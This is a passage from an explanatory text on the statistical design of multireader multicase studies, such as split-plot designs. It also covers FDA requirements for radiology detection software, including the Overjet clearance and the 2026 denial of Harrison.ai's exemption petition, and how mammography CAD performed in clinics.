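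Another way to use 3,600 readings is to have nine readers each read all 200 patients. On these estimates, that would give the same standard error as the actual trial, 0.0045, but each reader would do four times as much work. It would also be riskier, because if the software had in fact helped some readers much more than others, an average over nine readers would have been less reliable than an average over 36.

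The three-part formula from the hospital example covers all of these designs if its last term counts only the reader–case pairs that the study includes:

**variance of the average gain ≈ reader variance ÷ readers + case variance ÷ cases + remaining variance ÷ reader–case pairs**

Dividing a fully crossed study into four blocks cuts the number of reader-case pairs, and therefore the amount of reading, to a quarter. The remaining variance then contributes four times as much, while the first two terms stay the same.

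### Three ways to analyse the blocks

The standard Obuchowski-Rockette analysis assumes that all readers share the same cases, so Obuchowski and colleagues compared three methods that allow for blocks:

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Obuchowski-Rockette | 0.00415 | −0.0005 to 0.0159 | 0.068 |
| Marginal-mean analysis of variance | 0.00431 | −0.0009 to 0.0161 | 0.079 |
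| Gallas's U-statistic | 0.00404 | −0.0005 to 0.0157 | 0.064 |

The modified Obuchowski-Rockette method treats the 36 readers as one group but sets the covariance to zero for any two readers in different blocks. The U-statistic method keeps the seven terms of Gallas's formula but changes their weights, because pairs of scores now share a reader or a patient less often.

The marginal-mean method adds a term for the block to the model and measures how much readers' gains vary within each block. Its test statistic looks almost the same as the one for the MRI study:

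**F = MS(T) ÷ [MS(TR within blocks) + r(Cov2 − Cov3)]**

Here r is the number of readers in a block, which is 9, although MS(T) still uses all 36 readers. The formula for the degrees of freedom starts from 4 × (9 − 1) = 32, compared with 4 in the MRI study. The analyst can therefore estimate the uncertainty of the result much more precisely, so the interval extends only about two standard errors in each direction.

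In simulated studies with no true difference in AUC, all three methods produced false positives at close to the intended 5% rate, usually slightly below it. They had nearly identical power, the chance of detecting a true difference. Their 95% intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time, in both small and large samples. The simulations varied how much readers differed in general skill and in how much they gained, so the agreement isn't limited to one setting. However, they used the Roe-Metz model before Hillis showed how to make its two conditions fully identical.

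### Other ways to assign readers and cases

Obuchowski and colleagues also compare several designs for a smaller study. Efficiency is the variance of the two-block design divided by the variance of the design in question, so higher is better:

| Design | Readers | Patients | Total readings | Readings per reader | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-plot, two blocks | 6 | 120 | 720 | 120 | 1.00 |
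| Split-plot, four blocks | 12 | 120 | 720 | 60 | 1.33 |
| Fully crossed | 6 | 60 | 720 | 120 | 0.83 |
| Fully crossed | 6 | 120 | 1,440 | 240 | 1.16 |
| Unpaired readers | 12 | 120 | 1,440 | 120 | 0.90 |

The four-block design is more precise than the larger fully crossed study and uses half as many readings. It is also more precise than the two-block design, entirely because it has twice as many readers, since both have 120 patients and 720 readings. The efficiencies imply that differences between readers' true gains make up half of the two-block design's variance. In the mammography trial, these differences made up almost none of the variance, so extra readers would have helped less.

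With **unpaired readers**, one group judges the cases with the aid and another judges them without it. Bean and colleagues' trial of language models was unpaired, since each participant had either a model or their usual sources. Differences in general skill between readers no longer cancel out, because nobody serves as their own comparison.

The loss would have been severe in the mammography trial, though it looks small in the table. The errors in a reader's AUCs with and without the software had a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.43 for the two kinds of MRI. The high correlation is unsurprising, since the software adds marks to a mammogram but doesn't change the image. If 18 readers had read all 200 patients with the software and the other 18 had read them without it, the standard error would have been about 0.016 on the trial's estimates. That is more than three times the trial's standard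 error, even with twice as many readings.

In a **hybrid design**, each reader judges a separate set of cases in both conditions, so every block contains one reader. Because no two readers share patients, there is no covariance between their gains. With 50 patients for each of the 36 readers, the standard error in the mammography trial would have been about 0.0032. But the researchers would have needed 1,800 patients with a known diagnosis, 900 of them with cancer.

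In a **paired split-plot design**, each block of readers judges its cases in both conditions, as in the mammography trial. The name comes from *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies* (Chen, Gong and Gallas, 2018), which shows mathematically that the design can be more precise than a fully crossed design with the same number of readers and readings. Alternatively, it can achieve the same power with fewer readings. Either way, it needs more cases with a known answer.

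### Film and digital mammograms

Chen and colleagues demonstrate the design with a comparison of film and digital mammography. The data come from VIPER, an FDA project to find out whether reader studies could replace large clinical trials. *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, by Gallas, Chen and colleagues, describes the project. VIPER reused images from DMIST, a trial that had enrolled 49,528 women, but included only women with dense breasts.

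The researchers first planned a fully crossed study with 20 radiologists, 100 patients with cancer and 400 without. They then read Obuchowski and colleagues' paper and considered dividing the same readers and patients into four groups. *VIPER Supplementary Materials* gives the standard errors they expected and the variance estimates behind them. The same formula and estimates also give the last row of this table, a fully crossed study with only as many readings as the split-plot design. The three parts of the variance are in squared points:

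| Design with 20 readers | Patients | Readings | Reader part | Case part | Remainder | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | 500 | 20,000 | 0.50 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 0.021 |
| Split-plot, four groups | 500 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 3.25 | 2.09 | 0.024 |
| Fully crossed, fewer patients | 125 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 13.02 | 2.09 | 0.040 |

Dividing the patients among the readers cuts the reading by three quarters and raises the standard error by about a sixth. Dropping enough patients to cut the reading by the same amount would nearly double the standard error, and the study would miss the researchers' target of 0.03.

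Dividing the cases among readers requires 375 more patients with established diagnoses. In DMIST, doctors found 165 cancers among 19,897 women with dense breasts, so finding 100 cancers would mean screening about 12,000 such women. Confirming that a woman did not have cancer took up to 455 days of follow-up. VIPER's researchers could reuse these diagnoses, but they still ran short of patients. They wanted each radiologist to read mammograms from 160 patients without cancer, which would have required 640 such patients in four separate groups. They let the groups overlap instead, which cut the number to 320. This hardly affected the expected precision, which depended mainly on the numbers of readers and cancers.

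The researchers used the reading time they saved to run five studies with 20 radiologists each, varying the share of patients with cancer and how suspicious the other patients' images looked. The five studies took 20,382 readings in total, about as many as the single study originally planned. Gallas and colleagues estimated that the five studies cost as much as two fully crossed studies.

The standard errors were between 0.018 and 0.025, within the target. Film did slightly better in all five studies, by 0.005 to 0.047 in AUC, but none of the differences was significant at the 1% level the researchers had set to allow for five tests. DMIST had found digital mammography better by 0.11 in women with dense breasts, and all five 95% intervals exclude a difference that large. Gallas and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in the statistical analysis and the image processing. They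 did not have DMIST's original processing software, and nobody had calibrated their monitors. The split-plot design made the comparison precise, but the digital images differed from those the DMIST radiologists had seen.

### Choosing a design

Mall's study of three-dimensional mammography, *Implementation and value of using a split-plot reader design in a study*, found that readers and cases can partly replace each other. Mall suggests split-plot designs both when cases are hard to obtain and when readers are hard to recruit, but the two situations call for different numbers of blocks.

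If verified cases are scarcer than reader time, every reader should judge every case, because each extra reading of an existing case still adds some precision.

If reader time is scarcer, researchers should keep all their cases and divide them into blocks. Each reader still needs enough cases for a usable AUC, and Gallas and colleagues suggest at least 20 positive and 20 negative ones. A study with 100 verified positive cases and at least 100 verified negative ones can therefore have up to five blocks.

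## The FDA's test for detection software and the 2026 exemption petition

A company that wants to sell detection software in the United States has to design its reader study with the FDA in mind. The agency divides medical devices into three classes by how much control they need, and software that marks suspicious areas on scans generally belongs to the middle one, class II. Before selling it, the company must send the FDA a premarket notification, called a 510(k) after the section of the law that requires it. The company must then wait until the FDA finds the new device "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market (Federal Register, 2025).

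Federal regulations also set special controls for each type of class II device. Those for detection software, legally called a "medical image analyzer", are in section 892.2070 of title 21 of the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). The section requires test results that "demonstrate that the device improves reader performance in the intended use population". The company must also measure the software's accuracy when used alone and test enough cases from important patient groups to estimate accuracy in each group. The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved detection software for mammograms, breast ultrasound, lung nodules and tooth decay from class III, the strictest class, to class II.

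The law therefore specifies what a company must show but not how to show it. It sets no minimum gain and prescribes no measure of accuracy. The American College of Radiology (ACR) notes that the FDA commonly recommends MRMC studies as proof of improved reader performance, although the regulation doesn't explicitly require them. The recommendation comes from the 2012 guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment*, whose 2022 version the FDA still listed as final in July 2026. A company may ignore the guidance if it can satisfy the law in another way, but it risks the FDA deciding that it hasn't.

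### Which software needs evidence from readers

The requirement to improve readers' performance applies to three of the four main types of software that help radiologists interpret scans:

| Type of software | What it does | What the company must show, besides the software's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (892.2070) | Marks areas that may be abnormal | Readers perform better with it |
| Diagnosis (892.2060) | Assesses how suspicious a lesion is for cancer | Readers perform better with it |
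| Detection and diagnosis (892.2090) | Finds and assesses abnormalities | Readers detect or diagnose better with it |
| Triage (892.2080) | Alerts clinicians to urgent scans | Triage is effective, for example because clinicians see urgent scans sooner |

The rules for combined detection and diagnosis software are the most specific. The readers in the study must match the intended users in training, certification and years of experience. The company may enrich its test cases only if it does so to include enough patients from important groups.

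Triage software doesn't point to any part of the image or remove any scan from the queue, so a radiologist still reads every scan in the usual way. According to RAPS's *Chapter 8. Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, evaluators test such software mainly by running it alone. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* gives the example of BriefCase, which alerts clinicians to possible collapsed lungs. On 619 chest X-rays, 139 of them positive, it had a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 90.8%, and it sent alerts in about 13 seconds on average. These figures measure the speed and accuracy of the alerts, but not whether a radiologist reads a scan less carefully when no alert has come.

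Fully autonomous software, which would report a finding without a clinician, fits none of these four types. The regulations describe detection software as "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist", and triage software as working alongside normal care. A study of autonomous software would have no aided reader to measure, so the case for the software would have to rest mainly on its own accuracy. The standard would also have to be higher, since no clinician would be there to catch its errors.

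### Choosing the setting and the cases

The 2022 guidance covers detection software, including the detection part of a combined system. The FDA advises companies to send in their study plan for comment before they start, and describes three settings for the study.

In a field test, clinicians use the software on real patients as they arrive. This comes closest to normal practice, but it needs a very large number of patients if the disease is rare, as breast cancer was among the women in the DMIST trial.

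A company can instead run a retrospective reader study, in which it collects old scans with known diagnoses and asks clinicians to read them again. The study may include a much higher share of positive cases than clinicians see in practice. Or the company can run a stress test, a retrospective study with more difficult cases than usual. For software that detects colon polyps of all sizes, for instance, the company could add patients with small polyps.

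Both kinds of enrichment distort the results. If 500 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a radiologist with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% correctly calls 400 patients positive and wrongly calls 50 healthy patients positive, so 89% of the positive calls are right. If only ten have the disease, the same radiologist makes eight correct positive calls and 99 false ones, so just 7% are right. A company therefore can't take the reliability of a positive call directly from an enriched study. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC don't depend on the mix of cases in this way, but they can still change because of what the FDA calls context bias, in which readers notice how common the disease is in the study and become more likely to suspect it.

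A stress test can also exaggerate the benefit of the software. Suppose the software improves accuracy by ten points on difficult cases and by two on all others. If a tenth of patients in practice are difficult cases, the average gain is 2.8 points. In a study where half the cases are difficult, it would be six points. The FDA still encourages stress tests, because they need fewer cases and show how the software does on patients for whom help matters most. It advises against choosing cases according to how the software performed on them, because a company could then fill its study with tumours that its software finds.

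Even without enrichment, the cases may not resemble future patients. Selection bias arises when the patients or readers in a study don't represent the software's intended patients and users, for instance because all the readers come from one clinic. If a subgroup is missing, such as patients with a second lung disease, the FDA calls this spectrum bias. Including every eligible patient in order, or a random sample of them, reduces the problem. A company that uses scans from abroad should explain why the patients, clinicians and medical practice there are comparable to those in the United States.

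However the cases are selected, readers in a retrospective study know that no patient's treatment depends on their answers, and may therefore be more or less careful than they are in practice. The next section covers whether laboratory gains persist in clinics.

### Comparing aided with unaided reading

The usual control is the same clinician reading without the software. For software that acts as a second reader, the company could instead compare it with a second clinician, or with a similar product already on the market. The choice of control can decide the result, because software that improves on one radiologist may add nothing in a clinic where two already read every scan.

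The FDA recommends an MRMC analysis whether or not every reader judges every case. Companies should justify how many readers and cases they use, and their confidence intervals should reflect the variation among readers and among cases. If experts might disagree about the correct answers, the intervals should reflect that too.

The order of reading should match the way clinicians will use the software. If they will see its marks only after forming their own opinion, the study can use a sequential design, in which the reader judges the scan alone, then immediately sees the marks and may revise the judgement. Because the two judgements are minutes apart, factors unrelated to the software, such as the reader's tiredness, cause little difference between them.

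But the second judgement also benefits from extra time with the image, and this can look like a benefit of the software. Readers may also put less effort into the first judgement because they know that help is coming. To discourage this, researchers can randomly choose some scans to be judged only once and reveal which ones after the reader has answered, so that a careless first answer may be final.

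If clinicians will see the marks from the start, a crossover design fits better. Researchers randomly divide the cases into two groups:

| | First session | Second session, at least four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | Without software | With software |
| **Group B** | With software | Without software |

Suppose the software improves readers' performance by four points, and practice adds another two in the second session. The measured gain is six points in group A but two in group B, where practice improves the unaided readings instead. The average is four, the true value. If readers had judged every case without software first, the measured gain would have been six.

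The FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks between sessions whenever readers see the same cases more than once. A reader who remembers a scan may repeat the earlier answer or recall what the software marked, which causes reading-order bias. The agency says that longer gaps may be advisable and asks any company that wants a different gap for supporting data. Separating the sessions also makes the result more uncertain, because readers are inconsistent from day to day.

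Readers also need training with the software and the rating scale, using cases outside the test. Otherwise some of the measured difference would come from readers learning how the software works during the study.

### Endpoints and the reference standard

Before the study begins, a company should choose its endpoints (the measures it will use to judge the software) and state which results would count as success. Otherwise it could pick a favourable analysis afterwards, as would have been possible in the MRI study.

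The FDA recommends including a summary of the ROC curve, such as the AUC, in the primary analysis, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary endpoints. Researchers should get sensitivity and specificity from a real clinical decision, such as whether to call the patient back, rather than calculate them afterwards from the ratings. A reader can first answer yes or no and then give a rating that agrees with the answer.

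Location also matters when testing detection software. A radiologist might call a mammogram suspicious because of a harmless shadow in the left breast and miss the tumour in the right. If researchers score each patient as a whole, this counts as a correct answer. They can use versions of the ROC curve that give credit only if the reader marks the right place, but they have to define "right place" in advance. For instance, they could require the reader's mark to overlap the lesion, or the mark's centre to fall inside it.

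The reference standard can come from a biopsy or another established test, from later examinations, or from the opinion of experts. The FDA calls these experts "truthers" and says they should not also be readers in the study. A reader who had helped set the correct answers would more easily agree with them.

The experts and tests used to decide whether a patient has cancer can be wrong. If doctors call a patient healthy and never check again, the study may include a missed cancer as a negative case and count a false positive when the software finds it. This is called imperfect reference standard bias. Researchers could exclude everyone whose status they haven't confirmed, but that creates verification bias. Doctors order biopsies mainly for patients who already look suspicious, so a study limited to patients with biopsies would leave out most of the healthy people the software should leave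 unmarked.

### Limits on reusing test cases

Companies have good reason to reuse scans with a confirmed diagnosis, because such scans are expensive. But if a company tests ten versions of its software on the same scans and submits the best one, part of that version's lead will be luck that won't carry over to new patients. The FDA therefore discourages reusing cases after a company has retrained its algorithm. If only the appearance of the software's marks has changed, the company may be able to reuse the cases with new readers who don't know the earlier results.

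A company that still wants to reuse cases should draw them at random from a larger collection that keeps growing, and set a small fixed limit on how often it uses each case. The software's developers should never see the scans or the results for individual cases. A log should record every use of the data, who had access and the summary results, including those the company never reported to the FDA. After the study, the company should report results separately for reused and new cases. If the software does much better on the reused cases, it has probably become tuned to them.

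### One clearance from start to finish

Overjet, a company in Boston, makes software that outlines periapical radiolucencies on dental X-rays. These dark areas around the tip of a tooth's root are often a sign of infection. After a 104-day review, the FDA (2023) found in its letter of 21 September 2023 (K231678) that the software was substantially equivalent to products already on sale, and allowed Overjet to market it. Overjet's summary of the evidence, which Innolitics reproduces, names two such products.

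Overjet followed the guidance closely. It recruited 19 licensed US dentists to read 379 X-rays, of which 190 showed at least one radiolucency and 189 showed none. Each dentist read about half of the images with the software and the rest without it, then read them all again four weeks later with the conditions swapped. This fully crossed study produced 14,402 readings. Three endodontists, who specialize in the inside of the tooth, agreed on the correct answers. The primary endpoint was the AUC.

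| Measure | Change with the software | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | +0.048 | 0.030 to 0.066 |
| Sensitivity, per image | +13.6 points | 11.0 to 16.5 |
| Specificity, per image | −7.1 points (from 83.2% to 76.1%) | −9.9 to −4.2 |
| Sensitivity, per radiolucency | +16.2 points | 12.5 to 19.4 |

The gain in AUC is about the same size as in the aortic dissection study, but its interval is less than half as wide, and the p-value is below 0.001.

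With the software, dentists found more radiolucencies but also raised more false alarms. On average they called more images positive, but the higher AUC means that they also ranked the images better. With that improvement, they could probably have found more radiolucencies than before without raising more false alarms.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how common radiolucencies are. The software looks clearly useful in the study, where half the images showed one. An average dentist using it correctly called about 26 more images positive and raised about 13 more false alarms. If only a tenth of images in a dental practice showed a radiolucency, and sensitivity and specificity changed by the same amounts, dentists would correctly identify about 14 more positive images per 1,000 and raise about 64 more false alarms. The increases in correct identifications and false alarms would be equal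 if about a third of images were positive.

It also depends on what follows each error. A missed infection may spread, and the patient may lose the tooth. A false alarm may lead only to another examination, or it may lead to unnecessary treatment. The study didn't measure these outcomes.

The FDA has not published a rule for how much specificity can fall for a given gain in sensitivity. It recommends reporting both so that people can judge how the software might affect practice, but it gives both measures a secondary role. Overjet's summary describes the fall in specificity as slight and concludes that dentists "improve in detection", and the FDA cleared the software. The law requires better reader performance on appropriate measures of accuracy, but it doesn't require every measure to improve.

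Overjet also tested the software alone on 763 images, apparently the 379 from the reader study and 384 others. Its sensitivity was 88% and its specificity 82.2%. The dentists' specificity without the software was 83.2%, so their false alarm rates were similar. When the dentists used the software, their specificity fell to 76.1%, as would be expected if they kept most of their own false alarms and added some of the software's. If a dentist called an image positive whenever either the dentist or the software flagged it, and their errors were unrelated, specificity would be about 68%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of images differ, but nobody could have predicted the drop to 76.1% from the separate scores for the dentists and the software.

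The public summary gives only averages over all 19 dentists, so a buyer can't tell whether a few of them caused most of the false alarms. It also gives only the difference between the AUCs with and without the software, not the AUCs themselves. The correct answers are the opinion of three specialists, so a radiolucency that all three missed would count as a false alarm for any dentist who found it.

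### The petition to skip FDA review

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, a company that sells software for reading chest X-rays and brain scans, petitioned the FDA to let experienced manufacturers bring new products to market without a 510(k). According to the notice in the Federal Register, the exemption would have covered all four types of software in the table above. A company with one clearance for detection software, diagnosis software or a combination of the two could have launched new products of any of those three types. It would have needed an earlier triage clearance to do the same with triage software.

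In return, companies would have had to monitor their products after launch, provide more information about them and train users. The special controls would have stayed, so a company selling detection software would still have needed evidence that the software improved readers' performance. But the company would have decided whether its evidence was good enough. The ACR pointed out to its members that the company would also have had more freedom to choose a method other than an MRMC study.

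The outgoing Trump administration made a similar proposal in January 2021, to end 510(k) review for broad classes of devices, including detection software. AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* describes how the Biden administration dropped the plan.

Harrison.ai mainly argues that the current rules keep useful software from patients. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, it says the United States could be short 42,000 radiologists by 2033, yet AI helps with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology. The company wants to sell software that looks for more than 100 findings on one scan, as a radiologist does. An MRMC study of such a product would be very large, because researchers would need enough confirmed cases of every finding, including the rare ones.

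Harrison.ai calls MRMC studies costly and often unlike clinical practice. It supports a suggestion from the public comments that tests of the software alone should become the main evidence, arguing that clinicians routinely check the software's output. It also wants the FDA to accept more data from other countries and to count time saved as a clinical benefit. The company says that AI is already far more common in the European Union and the United Kingdom. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that regulators there require less evidence from readers, since hospitals may adopt software faster for other reasons.

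In its comment, the American College of Radiology (ACR, 2026) took a position between the two sides. It suggested that studies of reader improvement may matter less if only people qualified to read scans unaided are allowed to use the software, and that the FDA could then consider relying on the software's own accuracy. But many of the college's members doubted that one clearance proves a company's competence with other scans and parts of the body. They also feared that hospitals would have to test the products themselves, without payment, and that small practices couldn't afford to. The college added that the public would lose the 510(k) summaries, its main source of information about such products. Without Overjet's summary, for example, only the company and the FDA might know that dentists' specificity had fallen.

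The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition outright, arguing that AI in radiology can fail unnoticed. A broken scanner is usually obvious, but when software misses a tumour, its output looks the same as if there were no tumour. The society also said that software often does worse in a new hospital than where its developers tested it, and that systems for monitoring it after launch are still underdeveloped. Removing the review before launch would therefore leave almost no independent check.

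The proposal to rely on the software's own accuracy is the weakest part of the case for change. The 19 dentists in Overjet's study were licensed to read X-rays without help, so they were qualified users in the college's sense, and they could reject any mark. They still raised more false alarms with the software than either they or the software did alone, which a test of the software by itself would have missed. Harrison.ai's argument about cost is better, because a separate reader study for each of 100 findings may be impossible. That is a reason to look for cheaper reader studies, for example by dividing the cases among readers, as in the mammography trial.

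### Why the FDA refused

The FDA denied Harrison.ai's petition on 1 April 2026, about 160 days after the company filed it. By law, a petition of this kind is treated as granted if the agency doesn't answer within 180 days. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency had received more than 45 comments, most of them opposed to the petition.

Much of the refusal concerned what an earlier clearance proves. The FDA clears a product by comparing it with one already on the market. This doesn't show that the company will follow the same process for its next product, or that the process would suit the new product. A new use needs different experts, different patients and often a different kind of reference standard. The FDA also objected to treating detection and diagnosis software as interchangeable. Detection software has to find the suspicious area,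 while diagnosis software may only score an area the clinician has already chosen, so they need different tests.

The agency supported this with its own records. Over several years, it had put on hold every 510(k) that it eventually cleared under one product code for such software, each time partly because of faults in the performance tests or their results. Many of the companies already had a clearance for similar software. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* draws the opposite conclusion from the same record. Harrison.ai argues that if even experienced companies always fall short, the FDA should reconsider its requirements.

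The record alone can't show whether the holds stopped companies from selling software on the strength of bad studies or delayed good software over details. One would also need to know how often the product or its measured accuracy changed between the hold and the clearance. But the record does count against the petition in one respect. Harrison.ai wanted to use an earlier clearance as a sign that a company could judge its own evidence, yet companies with such clearances had regularly submitted evidence that the FDA found inadequate.

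The FDA may exempt a device if users would readily notice a harmful change in it before anyone was hurt. The petition claimed that radiologists would, because they see the scan along with the software's marks. The agency disagreed and, Carey reports, gave the example of a screening mammogram. When the software marks a suspicious area, the radiologist often can't tell from the image whether it is cancer. The patient then needs a biopsy, so if the mark was wrong, no one finds out until she has had the procedure. Because clinicians often can't see which marks are right, researchers running a reader study also need a reference standard, such as biopsies and follow-up, to score them.

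The FDA also found that the petition would have let each company assess its own product's risks and decide what monitoring was sufficient, with no way for the agency to evaluate the plan. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the limits of monitoring after launch among the agency's concerns. Al-Faruque (2026) notes in *This Week at FDA* that the agency also argued that the law did not permit the exemption.

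### Change-control plans

The FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans instead. In such a plan, a company describes the changes it intends to make to its software, how it will test each one and what results the new version must achieve. The FDA reviews the plan together with the product, and the company can then make those changes without a new submission each time.

Overjet, for instance, might want its software to mark fewer areas, in the hope of restoring dentists' specificity. With a plan in place, it could make that change if the new version passed the tests the FDA had agreed to. Since the law requires detection software to improve readers' performance, the plan would presumably have to explain how Overjet would check that the new version still improved dentists' performance. Testing the software alone would be cheaper, but it couldn't show whether dentists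 had started to trust the remaining marks too much.

The FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) shows what the agency expects of a plan. This order of 17 June added a 2023 decision to the regulations. The decision concerned software that estimates how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The company must document the planned changes and the methods for testing them, identify the risks and say how it will reduce them. In the labelling, it must tell users that a plan exists, list the versions and describe how users will learn of each change. New products of this type still need a 510(k). Because the software produces measurements, the company must show that its algorithms work as intended, but not that readers improve.

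These plans only let a company update a product that the FDA has already reviewed, whereas Harrison.ai's petition was about launching new ones. The company also objects that the plans don't change what evidence is required. The RSNA supports the plans but complains that they are voluntary and that companies use them inconsistently. It wants the FDA to make them mandatory and to let radiologists, as well as manufacturers, report when software stops performing as expected.

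Since the refusal, the FDA has kept its review in place while asking how to adapt it to newer kinds of AI. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments on how to assess them before launch and monitor them afterwards. The 2022 guidance was written for software that marks places on an image, and its rules for scoring marks would be hard to apply to a program that drafts a whole report.

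A month later, DeepHealth announced that the FDA had cleared its detection software for chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The software runs on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and it went through the ordinary 510(k) process.

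## Mammography software in clinics: how well reader studies predicted practice

The FDA approved the first detection software for mammograms in 1998, long before it published its guidance on reader studies. By 2008, radiologists were using such software on 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. The software's record in clinics shows whether good results on stored images led to better screening.

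### What the early evidence promised

Radiologists often call this software computer-aided detection, or CAD. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), Lehman, Wellman and colleagues describe the early supporting studies as laboratory tests of how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms. Such tests don't measure what a radiologist does with the marks.

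On the most optimistic view, the software would raise radiologists' sensitivity by 20%. Screening finds about four or five cancers per 1,000 women, so radiologists would find roughly one more per 1,000. Lehman and colleagues calculate that to find it, they would have to act on one correct mark and dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false ones.

Reader studies had more mixed results. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 women's mammograms with and without the software. Thirty-one of the women had an interval cancer, a cancer diagnosed between screening rounds after a mammogram that radiologists had judged negative.

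| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| **Readings of women with cancer: cancer identified** | 32.2% | 42.1% |
| **Readings of women without cancer: recalled** | 16.9% | 23.9% |

Seventeen of the 19 radiologists found more cancers with the software, and all 19 recalled more healthy women. Specificity fell by seven points on average, about as much as it did for the dentists in Overjet's study.

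The gain in sensitivity was less certain than the reported p-values, all below 0.01, suggested. The test used to calculate them treats the 589 readings of cancers as independent, although they came from only 31 women and 19 radiologists. Radiologists had also already missed these cancers once, so the software had more room to help than it would with typical cancers.

### The software in American clinics

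In 2007, a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published the first large study of the software in everyday use. They collected the records of more than 222,000 women screened at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. Seven of the facilities began using the software during that time, so the team could compare those facilities' results before and after.

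Specificity at those seven fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by almost 20%, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. The number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could easily have been due to chance, because only 156 of the women whose mammograms were read with the software had cancer. After adjusting for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities, the team estimated an AUC of 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it. An accompanying editorial called the results surprising and disappointing, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*.

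The software was not assigned at random, so a facility that bought it may have changed other things at the same time. The seven facilities also had fewer false alarms than the other 36 before they started using it, and unusually good results tend to move back towards the average. But their specificity fell well below the 89.2% at facilities that never used the software, so a return to the average is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Leaving out each facility's first three months made little difference, so the result did not depend on radiologists still learning to use the software.

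The small number of facilities is a weakness. The team's model allowed overall accuracy to vary between facilities, but apparently not the software's effect on accuracy. This would be like omitting σ²(TR), the term for differences between readers' true gains, from the analysis of the MRI study. The narrow interval therefore understated the uncertainty in the estimated harm.

A larger follow-up found much less harm. It covered 1.6 million mammograms from 1998 to 2006 at 90 centres. At the 25 centres that used the software, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, according to NEJM Clinician, and sensitivity did not change.

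Both studies began when the software was new and most mammograms were still on film. Lehman and colleagues therefore examined 625,625 digital mammograms, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. Their model also allowed the software's effect to vary between radiologists.

| Measure | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity** | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| **Specificity** | 91.4% | 91.6% |
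| **Women recalled, per 100 mammograms** | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| **Cancers found, per 1,000 mammograms** | 4.1 | 4.1 |

None of these differences was significant, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results. The study compared recalls but not biopsies. Radiologists did detect more ductal carcinoma in situ with the software, 1.2 cases per 1,000 against 0.9. Ductal carcinoma in situ is an early form of cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and may grow slowly or never become dangerous.

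The study was large enough to test the software's early promise. After adjustment, the odds of finding a cancer with the software were 0.99 times the odds without it, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 1.15, which excludes a 20% increase in the odds.

Confounding could still have hidden a smaller benefit. Radiologists may have used the software more often on difficult mammograms. The women also differed, with non-Hispanic white women accounting for 83% of the mammograms read with the software and 49% of those read without it. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for this difference and for several other characteristics. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Each radiologist was compared with themselves, as in an MRMC study, but the two sets of mammograms came from different women and often from different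 clinics. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result.

The studies disagree about how much harm the software did, but none found a clear gain in cancers detected. Not all reader studies had predicted a gain. According to Lehman and colleagues, the largest recent reader study, which used digital mammograms from the DMIST trial, found that the software's marks had no effect on radiologists' interpretations. The split-plot trial with 36 readers also found almost no change in AUC. Good reader studies could have given an early warning, but clinics had bought the software based on weaker evidence.

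### Readers behave differently in a laboratory

Even a large reader study may mislead if radiologists read differently when no patient depends on the answer. David Gur and colleagues asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had read in the clinic. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), they report that in the clinic the radiologists did significantly better and differed less from one another.

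If radiologists are less attentive in a reader study than in the clinic, the study could exaggerate the benefit of software, because they would miss more cancers that the software could detect. The study could also overestimate the variation between readers, which would lead researchers to recruit more readers than they need.

But the two settings differed in other ways. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that Gur's radiologists had detection software only in the clinic. In their own Australian study, ten expert readers reread up to 200 of their own past cases under conditions kept as similar as possible. The readers' ratings agreed with their clinical decisions at 0.72 in their usual workplace and 0.73 in a laboratory, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Other experts who read the same images twice in the laboratory agreed with themselves at 0.77,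 so the setting added little to readers' ordinary inconsistency. Agreement was lowest, at 0.69, when readers couldn't see the woman's earlier mammograms.

Soh and colleagues' readers tended to do better in the test than in the clinic, the opposite of what Gur found. The choice of cases may explain much of this. Each set was meant to include ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed. A reader who rereads ten missed cancers will probably find a few, so measured sensitivity would rise even if the reader were no better in a laboratory.

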